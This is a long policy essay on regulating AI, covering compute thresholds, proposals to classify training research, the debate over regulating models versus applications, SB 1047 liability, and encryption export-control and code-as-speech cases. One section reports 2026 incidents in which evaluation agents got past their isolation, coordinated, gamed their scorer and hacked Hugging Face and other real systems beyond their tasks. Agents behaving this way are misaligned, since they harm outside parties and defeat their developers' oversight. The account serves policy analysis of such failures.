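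Mark and Scher discuss a wider scheme that would let agencies classify research on how to build advanced AI, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They consider this a sound policy, alongside government approval for powerful models, but they expect it to be hard to defend in court. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. Stopping someone from publishing one would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. American courts allow these very rarely, and only when the government can prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the *Progressive* case the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They add that no agency currently has the power to classify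 such research, so Congress would have to pass a law.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further still. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of AI that could overpower humanity, wrote it as a model for governments. The treaty would restrict research that could bring such AI closer, including research on training methods that need far less computation. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. The draft would also forbid anyone from helping with prohibited research, including by "teaching" or "publishing". Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. *Article VIII*, a version of the same provision on the website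 of a book that argues for a halt, covers a broader range of research, including all work on approaches to AI other than machine learning.

Under either version, a mathematician could break the law by publishing a better training algorithm without switching on a computer. The drafters cite the born-secret rule, the old controls on cryptography and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for their plan.

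The treaty would also cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. It includes both rules because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a cap would weaken each year unless governments also held back algorithmic progress. This is much stronger support than an unnamed official's remark for Horowitz and Andreessen's prediction that governments which start by regulating AI as a technology will end up banning mathematics.

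However, it supports the prediction only for a government that is trying to stop AI from advancing. Better algorithms will let some capable models fall below a compute threshold, but a state that only wants safety reports from the largest developers can lower the threshold or add another test. The EU has added one by letting the Commission designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Suppressing the algorithm would be out of proportion to the aim of getting reports. Still, a government could begin by requiring reports and later decide to seek a halt.

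Enforcing a ban on ideas would depend more on watching people than enforcing a compute threshold does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many of the 28 measures he lists therefore involve watching people, including interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers, undercover operations, reviews of papers before publication, and monitoring software on work computers. He also argues that because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, researchers who want to know which ideas work at scale eventually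 need more computing power, which makes them easier to find.

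## Regulating a technology or regulating its uses

A law can regulate the wrong thing even if it doesn't restrict mathematics or cap computation. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made this criticism of SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that the bill regulated a general tool, when the danger lay in particular uses of it.

### The motor, the blender and the bomb

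In his newsletter letter *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways to solve various problems, and an application as a specific implementation of a technology that meets particular customers' needs. For example, an electric motor is a technology that becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

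Ng then imagines a law that makes the motor's manufacturer liable whenever anyone uses a motor to do harm. Manufacturers would either shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. A regulator could instead work out how blenders hurt people and require a remedy, and a government could ban a whole class of applications, such as certain munitions. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, so Ng concludes that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies or models.

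Ng says that AI models, like motors, have vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones, and that no developer knows how to build a model that nobody can adapt to harmful ends. People can fine-tune an open-weight model until its safety training is gone, and users have repeatedly found prompts that get harmful answers out of closed models. Ng's later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, adds that a bill with the wrong target would "fail to make AI meaningfully safer". So he thinks that regulating the technology has serious downsides and also doesn't work.

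Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he started AMI Labs, has held a similar view for longer. He told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). He was already sceptical of the European Union's proposed AI law, although that early draft sorted AI systems mainly by their uses.

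In 2023 LeCun and Ng discussed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun compares the pause to "a new wave of obscurantism". He said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but saw no point in regulating research and development. That October he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", as PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports.

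Ng distinguishes a tool from the purposes people use it for, whereas LeCun distinguishes the period before a product's public release from the period after. Both distinctions give the same result for a company that trains a model and then sells a medical chatbot. They give different results when a developer runs a powerful model inside its own laboratory and has nothing yet for sale.

Open-source developers made the same case. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, wanted rules for AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but none for the development of models. Investors went further. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued for "zero liability at the model layer", meaning the underlying model rather than the products that companies build on it. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) compares models to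 databases, as neutral tools. He says attackers might use them to work faster and on a larger scale, but phishing, deepfakes and misinformation are the same attacks as before. He would pursue the malicious users and spend more on defence. He likens making developers answer for other people's misuse to making carmakers pay for every accident by a driver who had modified the car.

The comparison with cars doesn't support Midha's position that model developers should have zero liability. Governments require cars to meet safety standards before sale, and American courts have long held carmakers liable when a poor design worsens the injuries from a foreseeable crash, even if the driver caused the crash. Ng can accept both rules, because a car is an application by his definition. Midha's position would give model developers more protection than carmakers have.

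### What the model can't see

Ng takes the idea that safety isn't a property of models from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives a more specific argument for it. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project is due and ask her to click on a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, not in the text, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. To ensure that a model wrote no phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

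Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model could reliably avoid helping him only by refusing to help with bioengineering at all. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

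This is a strong argument against relying on a model to refuse bad requests. But Narayanan and Kapoor add limits that Ng's summary leaves out. They say that the essay is mainly about misuse, that the argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that a few kinds of output, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 reply, disagrees with the essay less than the two titles suggest. It argues that some precautions make sense for the model and others for the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help.

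Deepfake pornography can be addressed both through rules about applications and through restrictions in the model. Ng proposed the first kind when he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he would love to see regulations to stop people making it without the subject's consent. The harm depends on context, and a model can't determine whether the person in a requested picture has consented, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a correction to their essay after a reader pointed it out. Many developers still make their models refuse all nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this crude fix worthwhile because the world loses much less when a model won't produce nudity than when it won't write emails.

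Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They want independent testers to find out what attackers could do with the newest models, so that defenders have early warning. Both measures apply to a model whatever it is used for, so they regulate a technology in Ng's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor don't endorse compute thresholds, and they call 10²⁶ rather arbitrary. But someone can accept their account of misuse and still want to impose duties on the companies that develop and host models.

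Ng is surely right that good uses outnumber bad ones, but his claim doesn't account for how severe the harm from a bad use can be. SB 1047 was about events such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and a single one could outweigh a very large number of helpful conversations. The more important question is whether rules on applications can reach the people who would cause such an event. These rules work well when a company brings a product to market, such as a diagnostic tool. But someone who asks a general chatbot for help breaking into a power company's network has no product to certify. Midha would leave that person to the police, which may be enough for fraud. After an attack that kills thousands of people, though, punishment comes too late and no attacker could pay for the damage.

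A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that he expected the same AI system to serve as an expert biologist in drug discovery, find weaknesses in computer code, and help someone develop dangerous compounds. He considered liability a useful tool but thought it would be hard to apply to such a system sector by sector.

### Liability in SB 1047

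Ng's hypothetical law on motors would hold a manufacturer responsible for any harm that users cause with its motors, however careful the manufacturer was. SB 1047 was never that strict, though its early versions came closer than the final one.

Ng wrote his letter soon after the California Senate passed the bill in May 2024. By Midha's account, the bill then required developers to certify before training that their models would not provide or enable "hazardous capabilities". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, gives the original legal standard as "reasonable assurance". Developers had to submit the certificates to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Midha took the requirement to mean that developers must prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms, and he warned of jail.

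That overstates the text, since even the March draft's standard was only what a developer could reasonably exclude. But Ng and Midha had identified a real problem, which is that a developer has much less control over what strangers do with a model than over its own precautions. If jailbreaks are as common as Ng says, an honest company could take every known precaution and still hesitate to sign.

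Wiener, the bill's sponsor, tried to allay such fears in his letter to Andreessen Horowitz. Goldman quotes him as insisting that the attorney general could sue only if a developer failed to evaluate its model or to take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This understated the attorney general's powers, because even the softened text that the legislature passed in August allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe.

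The August text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the criminal penalties for perjury, according to Kohler. It required the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol and its efforts to reduce risk. In September, VentureBeat wrote that the amended version would make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models "if they failed to take appropriate safety measures". In the motor analogy, the maker of an exceptionally large motor would have had to test it and write down its precautions, and would have been liable for a disaster that its carelessness helped cause. A careful manufacturer would have met the standard even if its motor ended up in a bomb.

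Negligence law ordinarily requires reasonable care, and American product law already makes manufacturers plan for misuse that they could have foreseen and designed against at a sensible cost. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), an essay on an online forum, defends this kind of liability against a commenter who had said that making cars or ladders "robust to misuse" is not part of a manufacturer's job. The essay's author had once agreed with the commenter but changed his mind.

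The final bill still left developers with serious uncertainty, because AI has few settled practices that a court could use to judge what care is reasonable. Daniel Jeffries, a start-up founder who told Goldman that he had read every version, called the standards frustratingly vague. Open-weight developers had more to fear, since they can't withdraw a model that others have modified. According to Kohler, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that downstream companies would hesitate to build on a model that its developer had to be able to shut down. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but this concern still applied to companies renting access to such models.

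After the veto, *Innovation Can't Win*, an article in Ng's newsletter, described the bill as making developers liable for "unintended harms caused by their models", but the vetoed version made them liable only if they had failed to take care. California, New York and Illinois later enacted laws that penalise companies for failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting an incident. These laws create no new liability for what users do. Ng's argument about the motor manufacturer was a fair warning about the bill he read in June 2024, but it hardly applies to them.

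The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 had no compute threshold, but it matched his example of disappearing blenders much more closely. It barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that LeCun, speaking at a trade fair in Paris, compared the ban to banning the printing press. The order did restrict a general tool regardless of its uses, so people with harmless purposes lost it too.

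### Boilers, peroxide and pathogens

The United States and the European Union both set a minimum energy efficiency for most industrial electric motors, whatever machines the motors will drive. Efficiency is a property of the motor, and the motor's manufacturer can improve it more cheaply than the many makers of pumps and fans can. Neither the US nor the EU uses its motor rules to try to prevent bombings. Whether to regulate a component or the finished product depends on which one has the property that causes the problem and on who can address it.

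Steam boilers are an older case. Nineteenth-century boilers powered boats, mills and locomotives, and could explode in any of them. In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress required inspections that year. In 1852 it passed a stricter law that listed permitted materials, limited the pressure and required a hydrostatic test, in which inspectors fill a boiler with water and raise the pressure to see whether it holds.

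Ng could fairly point out that these laws covered steamboats, which are an application. But in 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. In 1907 the state passed a law that led to general rules for how manufacturers built boilers, and these rules were much the same whatever the steam would be used for.

Governments also regulate some substances before anyone has chosen a use. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects surfaces, but terrorists have also made explosives from it. EU law bars members of the public from buying solutions stronger than 12% without a licence, although nearly all buyers would have a harmless purpose. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it may keep anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus, and its staff must pass security checks. These rules apply even if the staff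 only want to develop a vaccine, because someone could steal the culture or it could escape.

The motor in a guided bomb adds little to the danger. The bomb-maker could easily find another motor, and the explosive, which does the damage, can be controlled separately by law. By contrast, a weak boiler, concentrated peroxide and a live pathogen culture are dangerous in themselves or are the part that is hard to get. The people who later use them or are exposed to them often can't be relied on to prevent harm, either because they can't see the danger, like a steamboat's passengers, or because they intend the harm.

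The right comparison for a language model depends on the harm. For phishing, a model is much like the motor. It contributes little, since a human could also write a fluent email, and mail filters can catch the result. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it would be more like concentrated peroxide, which nearly every customer uses harmlessly but a few could use to cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted in 2024 that models were close to this. They wrote that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. They allowed that AI might come to help with those parts as well. So this disagreement with the defenders of thresholds is largely about what models can do, which changes as models improve.

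The boiler is the right comparison if a model can do damage without anyone asking it to. In 2024 such damage was mostly a prediction, and Midha called the idea of models going rogue to produce weapons highly unlikely.

Defenders who compare models to boilers should admit that inspectors could meaningfully test a boiler by putting it under pressure, and that no comparable test exists for a model. The 1838 steamboat law told inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe." Inspectors applied it very differently from place to place, and the explosions continued. Today's state laws, which let each developer write its own safety framework, are closer to the 1838 law than to the 1852 one. But according to Kohler, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who supported SB 1047, praised that bill for imposing no rigid designs or testing protocols on developers. His view and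 the worry that such laws are too vague are both reasonable while the science of testing is so young.

### Harm before there is a product

In July 2026, AI models that were not part of any product did damage. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill on tens of thousands of agents, which are models that work through a task on a computer over many steps. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's records to reconstruct what happened. Two of the three work for the evaluator METR and the other for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the agents got into its servers.

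OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. It disclosed three cases that July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. In all four, a Claude model was taking a hacking test built by an outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. One model identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that a company sharing the fictional target's name must be part of the exercise. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software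 package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other people's systems and stopped when it identified them as real.

The harm came from what the agents did when their developers ran them, not from the arithmetic that set the models' weights during training. Ng defines an application as something that meets a customer's needs, and no customer was using any of these models, so by that definition serious harm occurred without an application.

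Ng could reply that testing a model is also a use of it, and widen "application" to cover anything that anyone does with a model. That would make the claim that harm arises only in applications true again. But rules on applications would then apply in the developer's laboratory, months before there is a product, and LeCun wanted no rules there.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". (A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely.) Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the Hugging Face attack the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Anthropic's own assessment gives this reading good support. The company believes its four incidents would not have happened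 if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

If the fault lay in the sandboxes, a critic of thresholds could propose requiring secure ones for anyone who tests a model's hacking skills, whether the model took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations to train. Such a rule would regulate conduct, as the critics ask, but it would also regulate research and development. LeCun's diagnosis of the incidents is therefore hard to reconcile with his view that regulating research is pointless.

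His remark that the agents did as asked is harder to defend. OpenAI asked them to complete hacking exercises, and they targeted a company unrelated to those exercises. Anthropic's later experiments bear more directly on whether safety is a property of models. Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in the simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The setting was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models.

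Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation predicts real-world behaviour, and context also affected the results. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, the model that had attacked the company with the familiar name went ahead much less often. A better sandbox would have prevented the damage, and in some of the cases a better-behaved model might have too. That is roughly O'Keefe's position, and it is hard to reconcile with Ng's unqualified claim that safety is a property of applications.

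Defenders of duties on developers think the Hugging Face attack supports their position. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), by one of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot". Hugging Face could defend its servers, but only OpenAI could have contained the agents or stopped them at the source. There was no finished application to inspect, so a regulator who waited for one could not have acted.

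The incidents don't vindicate the laws with compute thresholds, however. SB 1047's prohibition on risky use made an exception for testing, so it would not have covered the evaluations, although the bill's other safety duties might have helped. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, but the reported damage was far below what the law counts as a catastrophe. Mandatory testing before release might also have missed the problem, since Anthropic says its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

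### Rules for both in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. It bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules arguably fit Ng and LeCun's principle of regulating uses. Other provisions apply to general-purpose models themselves, including the extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk.

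The provisions on models partly support the provisions on uses. A developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that want to build it into their products technical information, including what the model can and can't do. A firm that makes hiring software needs this information to meet its own obligations, because it didn't train the model and has limited knowledge of how it works. In terms of Ng's analogy, the blender company is responsible for the blender, and the motor company has to supply an accurate data sheet.

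The Act is also partly consistent with LeCun's boundary, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased internal OpenAI model, and a European developer that ran the same test on such a model might be exempt.

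## Earlier rules on encryption software and fast computers

In the 1990s, long before any law regulated AI models by the number of operations used to train them, the United States restricted exports of encryption software by key length and exports of computers by the number of operations they could perform per second. Industry fought both limits, arguing mainly that foreign buyers could get the technology anyway. The encryption dispute also led to several court rulings and the slogan "code is speech".

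### Limits on key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, so a computer that tests a million keys a second would need at most 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and the same computer could need almost 2,300 years to try them all.

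Until late 1996 encryption software was on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. Americans could use keys of any length at home. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

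The 40-bit limit became outdated. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a key from the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and the government began to allow 56-bit keys for companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the limits for most private buyers abroad in January 2000, but some of the weakened software remained in use. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using old export-grade keys, which put Americans at risk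 too.

A key-length limit is closer than a compute threshold to Horowitz's complaint about "how much math you're allowed to do", because it capped the strength of the encryption a company could sell abroad without special permission. But the limit applied to exports, so an American could encrypt a message at home with a longer key without breaking the rule.

### Three cases about publishing code

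The export rules also applied to people who wanted to share encryption programs for free, and some of them sued. Their cases depended partly on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language that other people can read, such as C or Python. A line of it might be "total = price + tax". A program called a compiler then translates the source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor can act on. On a common Intel processor, for example, 00000001 11011000 is an instruction to add one stored number to another. Hardly anyone reads object code to learn how a program works.

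Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code for Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, and a paper describing the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both. He sued in 1995, and the department then said the paper had not needed one. A district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in his favour and said that even object code was a protected language. In August 1997 she barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She suspended this order while the government appealed.

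A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion said that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* also quotes Fletcher's complaint that the rules let the government restrain speech indefinitely, "with no clear criteria for review", which made them a prior restraint. The government had argued that it cared only about what the code could do once compiled, but Fletcher answered that people write source code for human readers as well as for computers. She did not decide whether object code, the compiled form, was speech.

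She objected to a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion over a scientist's publications. A system with clear standards, deadlines and court review might have fared better.

On 30 September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules a few months later and Bernstein was able to post his code. The most famous ruling that code is speech is therefore not binding on any court. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that other judges have still cited it widely. He thinks people remember the ruling as broader than it was. On his reading, the panel held only that being code doesn't stop something from being speech.

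Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Commerce Department told him he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. A reader abroad could still have typed in the code from the printed chapter.

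The district court ruled against Junger because it considered encryption source code too functional to count as speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and it compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. However, it said courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and should apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a law that burdens speech can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than necessary. The government had just amended the regulations, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they met that standard.

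The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thought the reasoning in *Junger* proved too much, because everything is speech if conveying information about itself is enough to make something speech. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. The claim that no law may restrict arithmetic proves too much in the same way.

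*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) dealt more directly with what code does. Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only approved players can play them. In 1999, a Norwegian teenager and two others wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on the magazine's website. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans supplying tools for bypassing such protection, and a judge ordered him to take the program down and stop linking to copies elsewhere.

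The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech but upheld the order. It said DeCSS had an expressive part, which conveys information to programmers, and a functional part, which unlocks DVDs. It found that the order targeted the functional part and affected expression only incidentally. The court compared the program to a skeleton key. It also distinguished code from a blueprint or a recipe, which does nothing until a person understands it and decides to act, whereas someone can run DeCSS with a click without understanding it.

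The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* recognised code as a form of communication but still left governments room to regulate what programs do. Neither court treated a program's mathematical content as a reason to exempt it. Encryption is more purely mathematical than most software, yet even the judges who sided with Bernstein relied on his right to communicate his ideas.

Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to publish something, whereas a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations is running software, usually without showing it to anyone outside. The proposals for classifying AI research would let the government forbid a researcher to publish a training algorithm, and the rulings would help that researcher. They would do little for a company that objects to notifying a regulator about a training run. SB 1047's ban on risky releases would have been closer to these cases, although whether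 model weights are speech is a separate dispute.

### Tornado Cash

A more recent dispute concerns Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. The program checks that they are entitled to the money without revealing which deposit was theirs. It runs on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record of payments. It is made up of smart contracts, which are programs stored in that record, and its developers gave up the ability to change or stop the main ones.

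The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Some of its lawful users sued. On 26 November 2024 the appeals court held that smart contracts that nobody can alter are not "property", and the sanctions law allows the Treasury to block only property (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*). The law firm BCLP explains in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* that property is something an owner can control and keep others from using, and nobody could do either with these programs. It adds that the ruling may not help services whose operators keep some control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

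The ruling favored software, but it depended on the definition of one word in a statute, which Congress could change. The court did not find that the Constitution protects smart contracts from sanctions.

Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case, arguing in part that writing and publishing software is speech. She refused in September 2024. DL News reported that she accepted that coding can be expressive, but said that when a programmer uses code "to direct a computer to perform various functions, that code is not protected speech".

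Her sentence goes further than *Corley*, in which the court treated a working program as both speech and machinery and then considered whether the restriction was justified. *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* criticizes the distinction between speech and machinery. It was published by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that had used Tornado Cash and supported Storm in a brief. Coin Center argues that a later case, *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, displaced *Corley*. In *Sorrell*, the courts struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, and treated those records as speech without asking how expressive they were.

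Coin Center concedes that no court has expressly overruled *Corley*. In *Sorrell*, drug companies' salespeople read the prescription records to decide what to say to doctors, whereas a mixer carries out a transaction whether or not anyone reads its code. *Sorrell* is therefore a good reason to doubt that functional code falls wholly outside the First Amendment, but a weaker reason to think that a law about transmitting money must satisfy the strictest constitutional test because software does the transmitting.

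A jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, stresses what he did besides writing code. It says that he and his partners paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profit, and that he kept going after learning that criminals were using it.

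Storm has asked Judge Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. A group supporting him warned that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code other people misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from such prosecutions. Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges. In August 2026, with his request for acquittal still pending, Failla postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

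Storm may still win the case, but his most promising arguments concern what counts as transmitting money and how much control he had over the service. A compute threshold has nothing to do with transmitting money, and a developer that trains a large model controls the training run, since it decides when to start and can stop it.

### What the laws of mathematics prevent

In July 2017 Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, announced plans to make technology companies help the police read encrypted messages. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the company can't read the messages it carries. A journalist asked Turnbull whether the laws of mathematics would therefore trump the laws of Australia. He called the laws of mathematics "very commendable" but said "the only law that applies in Australia is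 the law of Australia".

People around the world mocked this answer, and they were right to if he meant that a statute could make a company decrypt a message without the key. A parliament can, however, order the company to redesign its service so that it keeps a copy of each key. Security experts think this would be a serious mistake, because thieves and foreign spies would try to steal the copies, and criminals could switch to other software. These are strong arguments about the law's effects, but parliament's authority to pass it depends on the country's constitution.

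Australia's eventual law, passed in December 2018, lets agencies require companies to help with investigations but forbids the agencies to demand a "systemic weakness" in encryption. So parliament regulated encryption and took account of at least part of the technical objection.

Opponents of the American export rules made both legal and practical arguments. Bernstein said that the government was not allowed to license his publications. Others set out to show that the rules couldn't work. Because printed code was exempt, supporters of an encryption program called PGP published its source code as books in 1997, shipped them to Europe and had volunteers scan more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program. The export rule looked absurd afterwards, but that didn't make it unconstitutional, since a judge could uphold or strike down a rule whether or not it worked.

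Developers can comply with a compute threshold. They can estimate their training operations closely enough to know whether the total is near 10²⁶, and then write the reports that the law requires. Critics may still be able to show that developers will find ways around the threshold. If so, legislators should change or drop it, but that wouldn't show that mathematics makes training compute impossible to regulate.

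### Licences for fast computers

American export controls on computers were explicitly based on how fast a machine could do arithmetic. From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The rating was theoretical because it was calculated from the machine's design, mainly the speed of its processors, rather than measured on real work. A computer rated at 28,000 MTOPS could in principle perform 28 billion operations per second. Nvidia's A100 is roughly 11,000 times as fast, although the two ratings count operations slightly differently.

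Manufacturers needed a licence to export computers above a performance limit that varied by destination. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes the four tiers of countries that the Clinton administration set up in 1996. Exports to Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The argument was mostly about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The government feared that weapons designers there would use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions or design missiles and aircraft.

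| When set or announced | Limit for exports without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, before the tiers existed |
| 1994 | 1,500, before the tiers existed |
| January 1996 | Tier 3: 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | Tier 3: 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | Tier 3: 28,000 for military and civilian buyers alike |
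| January 2001 | Tier 3: 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 |
| February 2006 | A new measure, weighted teraflops, replaced MTOPS |

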